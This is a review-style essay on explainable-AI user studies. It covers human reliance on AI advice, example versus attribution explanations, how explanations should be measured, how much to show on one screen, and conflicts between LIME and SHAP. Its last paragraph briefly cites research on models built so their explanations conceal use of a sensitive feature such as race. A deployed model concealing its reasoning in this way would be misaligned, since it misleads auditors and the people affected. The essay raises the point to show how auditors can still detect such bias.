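In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people notice that an AI is wrong. They recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then saw the AI's predictions and judged the same cases again while thinking aloud. For eight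 cases they also saw LIME attributions. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was correct in 62.5% of the cases.

| Task | Alone | With attributions | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% correct | 61% | 71% |
| Biographies | 60% correct | 64% | 71% |

People working with the AI did better than either did alone when its advice was explained with examples, a result few studies have found. When the explanations were attributions, people accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, and gained little or nothing.

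Participants overruled the AI mainly because they had a strong hunch about the answer, thought its explanation treated a feature wrongly, or saw signs that it was unreliable on that kind of case. Attributions interfered with the hunches. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the biography. The bar charts also led people to judge exact weights. Someone may be sure that occupation affects income without knowing how long its bar should be. A few participants rejected correct advice over minor disagreements about these weights.

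Similar examples left people free to judge the case first, and also showed the AI's record on them. When participants had been right on their own and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 13 times out of 15 if the AI had also been wrong about both examples, and 11 times out of 23 otherwise.

The examples may therefore have been useful more because they showed the true answers than because the cases were similar. This would explain some conflicting results. Valerie Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over attributions, but used only examples that the AI had classified correctly. Cau and Spano based their examples on Valerie Chen's design but showed only what the AI had predicted for three similar applicants, and their examples had no measurable effect. For example, a loan officer learns much more from a past borrower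 with two missed payments if the screen shows both that the AI predicted repayment and that the borrower defaulted.

Eleven participants preferred attributions, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Those who preferred attributions mostly found them quicker and easier to use, but seven of the eleven had made better decisions with examples. Examples worked better on average, so we would expect most people to do better with them whatever they preferred. Each participant also made only eight decisions with each type, which is too few to establish what suits one person. The result shows that people can't be relied on to pick the better explanation, but it doesn't show that they tend to pick the worse one.

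### Ninety-seven studies with mixed results

The studies so far disagree partly because they measured different things. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies from the previous five years. For those that compared explanations with no explanation, it listed which found a benefit and which found no effect, harm or a mixture. The totals below come from counting the studies in those lists. Some studies appear in both groups because they tested several explanations.

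| Measure | Benefit | No benefit or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| How well people thought they understood | 8 | 3 |
| How well they understood when tested | 8 | 7 |
| Quality of decisions made with the AI | 9 | 3 |

Explanations increased people's sense of understanding more reliably than their actual understanding. Rong and colleagues describe one study in which people thought they understood less once they had to apply their understanding. The review by Rong and colleagues also found that questionnaire answers often matched behaviour only weakly. For instance, some people said they trusted a model and then ignored its suggestions.

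The last row is more favourable to explanations than a sceptic might expect, but these counts don't reflect how large or careful each study was, and more recent experiments have been less favourable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation did not improve their accuracy further, although their confidence rose. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

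Different explanations can score best on different measures, even within one experiment. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studied software that predicts how a business process will turn out. Among people who believed the AI was highly accurate, those shown rules were the most confident in their decisions, while those shown counterfactuals agreed with the AI most often. The counterfactual group agreed even when the AI was wrong, which made their decisions less accurate. Cau and Spano's exploratory result had been the opposite, so it is too early to recommend counterfactuals for reducing overreliance.

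*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which how explainable people found a system was closely associated with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy. If that holds generally, a favourable rating is good evidence that users will trust a system but much weaker evidence that their trust is warranted.

### Why preference still matters

One argument for giving users the explanations they prefer is that an explanation can help only if they use it. In most of these experiments, participants were paid to look at an explanation already on the screen, but a busy loan officer can ignore it. Suppose one type of explanation would help her catch 10 more errors per 1,000 applications if she always read it, but she finds it tedious and reads it only a fifth of the time. Another would help her catch only 4 more if she always read it, but she reads it four times out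 of five. She would then catch 2 extra errors per 1,000 applications with the first type and 3.2 with the second.

Many people skip explanations that they have to open, as Bahel and colleagues found with their students. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants missed a test hidden in the explanations and decided so quickly that the researchers doubted they were paying attention. The researchers admit they hid the test too well. Accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help. Participants took a little over half as long to decide when the AI agreed with their first choice, and the researchers ask whether people study explanations only when the AI disagrees.

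Valerie Chen and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and others, who found that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. An explanation that people find pleasant to use lowers that effort, so liking can have practical value even if it doesn't indicate the explanation's quality.

People can use an explanation eagerly and still not benefit from it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on a shift plan. The participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but accepted no more or less of the advice and felt no more confident in their decisions. They also spent less time looking at the shift plan itself. The explanations seem to have replaced their own checking, when a hospital would want explanations to encourage it.

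A sensible designer would therefore first test whether explanations help people, then use preference to choose among those that pass, and track whether people keep opening them. The placebic explanations would fail that test, however satisfied people were with them.

### A measure for each goal

The sceptic also assumes that the purpose of explanations is to help people make good decisions. That is true for a loan officer, but some users have no decision to make. For each of the main explanation goals, the table gives a suggested measure and another that could mislead.

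| Goal | Suitable measure | Potentially misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to follow advice | Correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong advice | Agreement with the AI |
| Understanding the model | Predictions of its output on new cases, and recognition of what the explanation leaves out | Self-rated understanding |
| Changing the result | Whether the user's plan would produce the result she wants | How clear she found the explanation |
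| Learning the subject | A later test without the AI | Accuracy while the AI is helping |
| Finding faults or bias | Share of planted faults found, and false alarms | How fair the system seems |
| Contesting a decision | Share of wrongful decisions that people challenge on good grounds | Acceptance of the decision |
| Satisfying curiosity | Enjoyment and voluntary use | Accuracy |

Most of these tests need a comparison group that gets no explanation. Rong and colleagues recommend one because, when a study compares explanation types only with each other, one always comes out best, even if none of them helps. They also advise researchers to record both opinions and behaviour, and to test people on a task close to the real one.

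Judging explanations by whether they convince people that a model is fair can be badly misleading. Rong and colleagues conclude that explanations are not good at this, but for an auditor that may be a strength, because an explanation that made a biased model look fair would hide the bias she is looking for. A better test is whether people can find the bias. In one study they reviewed, people recognised biased decisions with 88.9% accuracy and described the bias correctly 66.7% of the time.

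Contesting a decision needs its own test because the explanation that best helps people do it may be a poor one for other goals. Suppose the bank has recorded the refused applicant's debt ratio as 45 when it is really 10. With the right figure, her score would be 0.1 and the bank would approve the loan. If she is shown only a counterfactual in which she earns 67 thousand, she won't see that debt played a part, and she would probably start looking for a better-paid job. The attribution list was a poor guide to what she should change, but it shows that her debts counted against her. She has hardly any debts, so she would know at once that something was wrong.

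## Whether more explanation types on one screen help or overwhelm

If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, she would do best with a screen that shows the attribution list next to the counterfactual. This favours a universal explanation interface, since nobody knows in advance which explanation will expose a mistake. But each type of explanation on the screen takes effort to learn to read, and it may seem to contradict the one beside it. Someone who can choose among several explanations may also settle on the one that confirms what she already thought.

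These problems need different remedies. A tidier layout could save effort, but it would not reconcile two lists that name different factors.

### Three methods, together or in turn

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same three explanations in DashAI, free software for training machine-learning models without writing code. One explanation ranked the features by their importance to the whole model, another showed how predictions change as one feature varies, and the third gave SHAP attributions for a single case. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts first watched a video on how to set up and read the explanations. Half of each group then worked through them one after another, and the other half analysed all three together.

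Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.38). Across all 20 people, the median rating was 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for the other six items, which included completeness and trust. Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts, who wanted more detail, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues don't report averages for each group or condition, or scores from the standard usability questionnaire they also gave participants. The closest measure of usability is the share of people who completed each task. According to the study's task list, the completion rates for people who used the methods one at a time were 100%, 90% and 80%, with SHAP the lowest, and 90% of those who had all three together were able to analyse them jointly.

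This is weak evidence that a fuller screen does no harm. Judging by the test statistic, if we picked one person at random from each condition, the one from the better-liked condition would be more satisfied about 62% of the time. With ten people per condition, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that figure was above about 80%. Nobody saw just one method, so the study compared the order in which people meet three explanations and can't show whether three are too many.

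### Sliders, labels and edited birds

A designer can also keep several explanations available and let people control how much they see. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tried this with mock-up explanations of bird identifications. They used heatmaps, lists of named traits and prototypes, and presented each in four ways:

- a static picture;
- a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation;
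- labels that appeared when the user pointed at part of the bird or the list;
- menus that changed the bird itself, such as the colour of its wing, and updated the prediction and explanation to match.

Panigrahi and colleagues call the menus "counterfactuals", but they work like a "what if" tool, because users make the changes themselves.

The 24 participants varied in their knowledge of birds and machine learning, and all had some connection to a university or research body. Each tried all 12 combinations, with about two minutes for each. They preferred the pop-up labels to the static pictures and the menus, and found the labels made it easiest to connect a region of the photo with a part of the bird. Half said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. Some used it to simplify a crowded explanation, and others started with little and added more.

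Of the 24 participants, 12 found the menus overwhelming and 20 found them useful for understanding how the AI reasoned, so at least eight thought both. The six menus had two options each, which made 64 possible birds, and one change could alter the picture, the prediction and the explanation at once. The study's design implies that six participants were beginners in both birds and machine learning. Five of them found the menus confusing, compared with seven of the other 18.

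Yet the menus also cleared up problems that the static pictures had caused. Sixteen people were confused by the trait lists, which crossed out any trait not visible in the photo. By editing the bird and watching the list change, six of them worked out what the crossing-out meant. An extra tool can thus make another explanation easier to read, so you can't judge how hard a screen is to understand just by counting the items on it.

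Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers choose a default view that is enough on its own for a first reading, stop users from changing several things at once, and limit the range of possible changes and results. The researchers did not build and test an interface that followed this advice. What people did unprompted gives the second recommendation some support. In 61 of the 72 trials with menus, they made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next.

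Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the four presentations. Any difference would have been hard to explain, because someone who edits a bird sees many more predictions than someone who looks at one picture.

### The same information with and without controls

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in Karlsruhe designed to separate the effect of control from the effect of extra information. In the study, 64 students of technical subjects had half an hour to work out how a model made its decisions. The model used five features, only three of which affected the result. The features were labelled only A to E so that the students could not guess from everyday knowledge.

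Everyone could choose from the same ten cases and ask for sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group's searches always used neutral settings. Another group could use sliders to make the search more or less likely to change each feature, or to leave a feature out. For the third group, the software moved the sliders at random before each search, and the students could only watch.

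| | Neutral settings | Random settings | Student's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with neutral settings, counting the cases they opened and the sets they requested. They learned no more, found the work more demanding and frustrating, and thought they understood the model less well. Given the spread of scores, the sliders may have raised average understanding by about 0.6 points or lowered it by about 1.2, so a large benefit is unlikely.

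The students did not all have exactly the same information, because moving a slider can bring up counterfactuals that the neutral settings would not produce. This should have helped the students with sliders, which makes their lack of progress more telling. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies credited interaction with benefits that came from the additional information it provided.

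The study has limited bearing on universal interfaces, because its sliders adjusted how one explanation type was calculated, while a loan applicant who opens a tab marked "similar cases" has a much simpler choice to make. The task was also abstract, and most students did well at it in every condition. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that control is valuable in itself. Kölmel and colleagues advise designers to start with sensible defaults, reveal further controls in stages, and tell users what they could learn from each one, but they haven't tested this advice.

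### Twenty-three ways to get a loan

Two experiments with non-experts address more directly how much to put on the screen. In the first, reported in the doctoral thesis *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023), 80 people advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. All saw SHAP attributions, one card per factor. Some also got background information about the model and about insurance, some got an interactive display of how the price would change if one factor changed (the information in a response curve), and some got both.

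| What people saw | Correct answers (out of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions only | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Attributions and background | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Attributions and price changes | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| All three | 15.1 | 4.8 |

Adding background information or a second explanation type made people significantly more satisfied. Neither significantly improved understanding, though the background information came close (p = 0.06). Other comparisons of liking and learning have found a similar pattern. However, the test covered only which factors affected the price, in which direction, and whether they would affect another customer in the same way. It didn't cover what would happen if a factor changed, so people had no chance to show what they might have learned from the second explanation type.

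Bove's second experiment varied the number of counterfactuals. The 109 participants read about a freelance designer whose loan application had failed. One group saw a single counterfactual and another saw 23, each on its own card. A third group saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including filters and a rating of how feasible each change was.

| | One counterfactual | 23 counterfactuals | 23 with comparison tools |
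|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 7) | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who complained of complexity | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| People who picked out the most feasible changes | – | 4 | 10 |
| People who combined changes from separate cards | – | 8 | 7 |

The groups with 23 cards complained more about complexity but understood the explanation significantly better. An interface can therefore seem too complicated and still teach people more than a simpler one. Cutting the cards back to one in response to the complaints would have reduced users' understanding.

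However, some participants misread the longer set in a new way. Each card described a complete change that would have secured the loan by itself, but they treated the cards as a list of steps. One combined three cards and thought the applicant should ask for less money, find a new job and wait ten years. The comparison tools hardly reduced this mistake and did not improve test scores. They seemed to help people find changes the applicant could realistically make, though only 10 people managed this even with the tools.

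Twenty-three cards of one type may also be easier to take in than three explanations of different types. Someone who has understood one counterfactual can read the next in the same way, but she has to learn how to read a heatmap or a rule from scratch. Bove's result is good evidence for showing several counterfactuals but only indirect evidence for showing several types of explanation.

In these experiments, extra material reduced people's comfort more clearly than their comprehension. But the participants were laboratory volunteers, who keep going when overwhelmed, while a real applicant may close the page. Even in the laboratory, Bove had to exclude nine of the 91 people recruited for the insurance study because they answered the questions without touching the interface. This is the best argument for designing the default view carefully, since some people will see only the explanation that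 appears first. Bahel and colleagues similarly found that most students read an explanation only if it opened by itself.

Of the ways to reduce users' effort, showing details on demand has the strongest support, because people who compared Panigrahi and colleagues' pop-up labels directly with a static version preferred the pop-ups. The evidence on defaults is weaker. Panigrahi's and Kölmel's teams both recommend choosing a good default, but neither compared one default view with another, so designers still have to find out which explanation to show first.

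### When two lists of factors disagree

A screen that shows both LIME and SHAP explanations, as IXAII's does, can give an applicant two different lists of what counted against her. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One remembered a refused loan for which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal, while another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

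Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures. The table applies them to the refused applicant's two attribution lists, each made by comparing her with a different reference applicant. From largest factor to smallest, the first list is missed payments (−1.2), debt (−0.6) and income (−0.5), and the second is income (−1.5), missed payments (−0.6) and debt (−0.2).

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
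|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two factors that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both and push the same way | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of factors in the same order | 1/3 |

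None of the measures compares the sizes of the attributions. Nearly all the interviewees thought comparing them would be pointless, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

The researchers then ran six attribution methods on models of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants by risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, perhaps because it had 20 features instead of seven. With news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But when LIME and SHAP divided photographs into the same large patches, their rankings almost matched, with a correlation of 0.90. Sarpong and Commey give a single median for this comparison, which does not appear among Krishna and colleagues' main results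 and does not show how much agreement varied with the data.

The methods also disagreed more when the list of factors was longer. So an interface that lists only the top few factors would show fewer contradictions, but the methods would disagree just as much about the factors it left out.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time it was offered, and the least popular method 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 23% amounted to a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no way of resolving them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.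 A loan applicant would have even less to go on than these participants, who knew what the methods were.

A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), describes how developers can train the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong, so a designer shouldn't present agreement as proof that the explanations are correct.

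Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which list is correct is usually a mistake, because the methods calculate different things. One hidden choice is how to leave a factor out. To measure the effect of the applicant's income, a method must replace it with another income, such as a random borrower's or one typical of people with her debts and payment record. The two replacements give the same result only if income is unrelated to the other facts. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and others that no attribution method can have all the properties on a short list of reasonable ones, so better algorithms will not remove every conflict. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report their choices. A bank could similarly print "compared with an applicant who earns 50 thousand and has no missed payments" above the list.

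### Different answers to different questions

A counterfactual and an attribution list can name different factors without disagreeing, as they did for the refused applicant. Krishna and colleagues' measures would make no sense here because a counterfactual doesn't rank factors.

Bove's thesis classifies such cases. "Competing" explanations come from one method applied to one case, such as the 23 counterfactuals, some of which involved increasing the designer's savings and others reducing them. "Unstable" explanations arise when one method gives very different reasons for two nearly identical cases. "Incompatible" explanations come from different methods applied to the same case. A universal interface could contain all of these, but they don't all indicate a fault. Two competing counterfactuals can both be correct, since each describes a different route to approval. Instability is more worrying,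 because two applicants with almost the same finances would reasonably expect almost the same reasons.

Bove counts differences between local and global importance scores as incompatibility, which seems too strict, since local scores describe a single prediction and global scores describe the model as a whole. Users may still mistake one for the other, as dashboard users did in a small study by Barbu and colleagues. DashAI puts the same two kinds of information side by side.

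The usual remedy is to label each explanation with the question it answers, such as "What counted against me?" or "What could I change?" IXAII's guide does this, and people liked it in seven interviews, but Speckmann and colleagues did not compare it with a version without labels. Labels should work well when a counterfactual appears beside an attribution list, but they can't help when LIME appears beside SHAP, because both lists would carry the same label.

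For that case, the interface could warn users when the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues did not test a warning, but their results suggest that one would be hard to design well. If it appeared whenever two lists ranked a factor differently, users of a text classifier would see it on almost every output and soon stop reading it. A warning that appeared only when the methods disagreed about whether a factor helped or hurt would be rarer and more useful. It should also tell the user what to do next. "These methods disagree" would leave most applicants worse off than before, whereas explaining that the lists compare them with different people would at least tell them why the methods disagree.

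Showing one attribution list is often simpler. A second list takes up space without answering a new question, and the designer can check more easily than the applicant which method is more faithful. TalkToModel does this check automatically and keeps the most faithful one. Developers who want to compare methods could open the other lists.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

A user who can choose between conflicting explanations may choose the one she agrees with. In Krishna and colleagues' study, 32% of the reasons participants gave for preferring one explanation were that it better matched their intuition. Choosing this way can defeat the purpose of an explanation. Suppose a loan officer believes that missed payments should decide most cases. If one explanation ranks missed payments first and another ranks the applicant's age first, she may dismiss the second as a quirk of the method,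 even though it is the only sign that the model is treating older applicants unfairly.

But intuition can sometimes be a good guide. One participant noticed that a method gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might mean the data was biased. An experienced officer who rejects an absurd explanation may be right. We can't tell from the study whether participants were using good judgment or wishful thinking, because nobody knew which of the conflicting explanations was more accurate.

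Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interactive tools might also let users keep editing the input until the explanation fits what they already believed, but they did not measure whether anyone did this. In the Karlsruhe study, students with sliders left out a third of the features on average, compared with 14% under random settings. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as a way of making the task manageable, which is plausible because the features had no names and the students had no opinions about them to defend. A loan officer who could leave out features called "age" or "postcode" might do so to defend an opinion about them.

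Some evidence also suggests that showing more explanations can make people rely less on their prior beliefs. Bove asked participants in the loan experiment which examples they would use to explain the refusal. Among the 35 people who saw one counterfactual, 21 added reasons that the interface had not given, such as that the designer needed a steadier job. In groups of about the same size, 15 people did so with 23 counterfactuals and 11 with the comparison tools. Bove labelled the answers without knowing which interface each came from, then compared the labels between interfaces and grouped them into themes. This was one of many comparisons in her analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that people use their own theories when an explanation leaves out too much.

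A designer can make selective reading harder by giving everyone the same default and by placing explanations that answer the same question side by side, so that nobody sees the agreeable one without also seeing the other. None of these studies tested either idea directly. One possible test would give loan officers a model's verdict, include an explanation that reveals a fault in it, and count how many officers find and report the fault when a more comfortable explanation is also available.

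A bank that sends each applicant a single explanation can also pick the method that makes its decisions look most reasonable. Showing several explanation types would make this harder if at least one of them doesn't depend on the method the bank has chosen. Bove describes research in which a model makes the same predictions as another, but its explanations hide its use of a sensitive feature such as race. Because the predictions stay the same, an auditor who compares the decisions group by group could still find the bias that the attribution list conceals.
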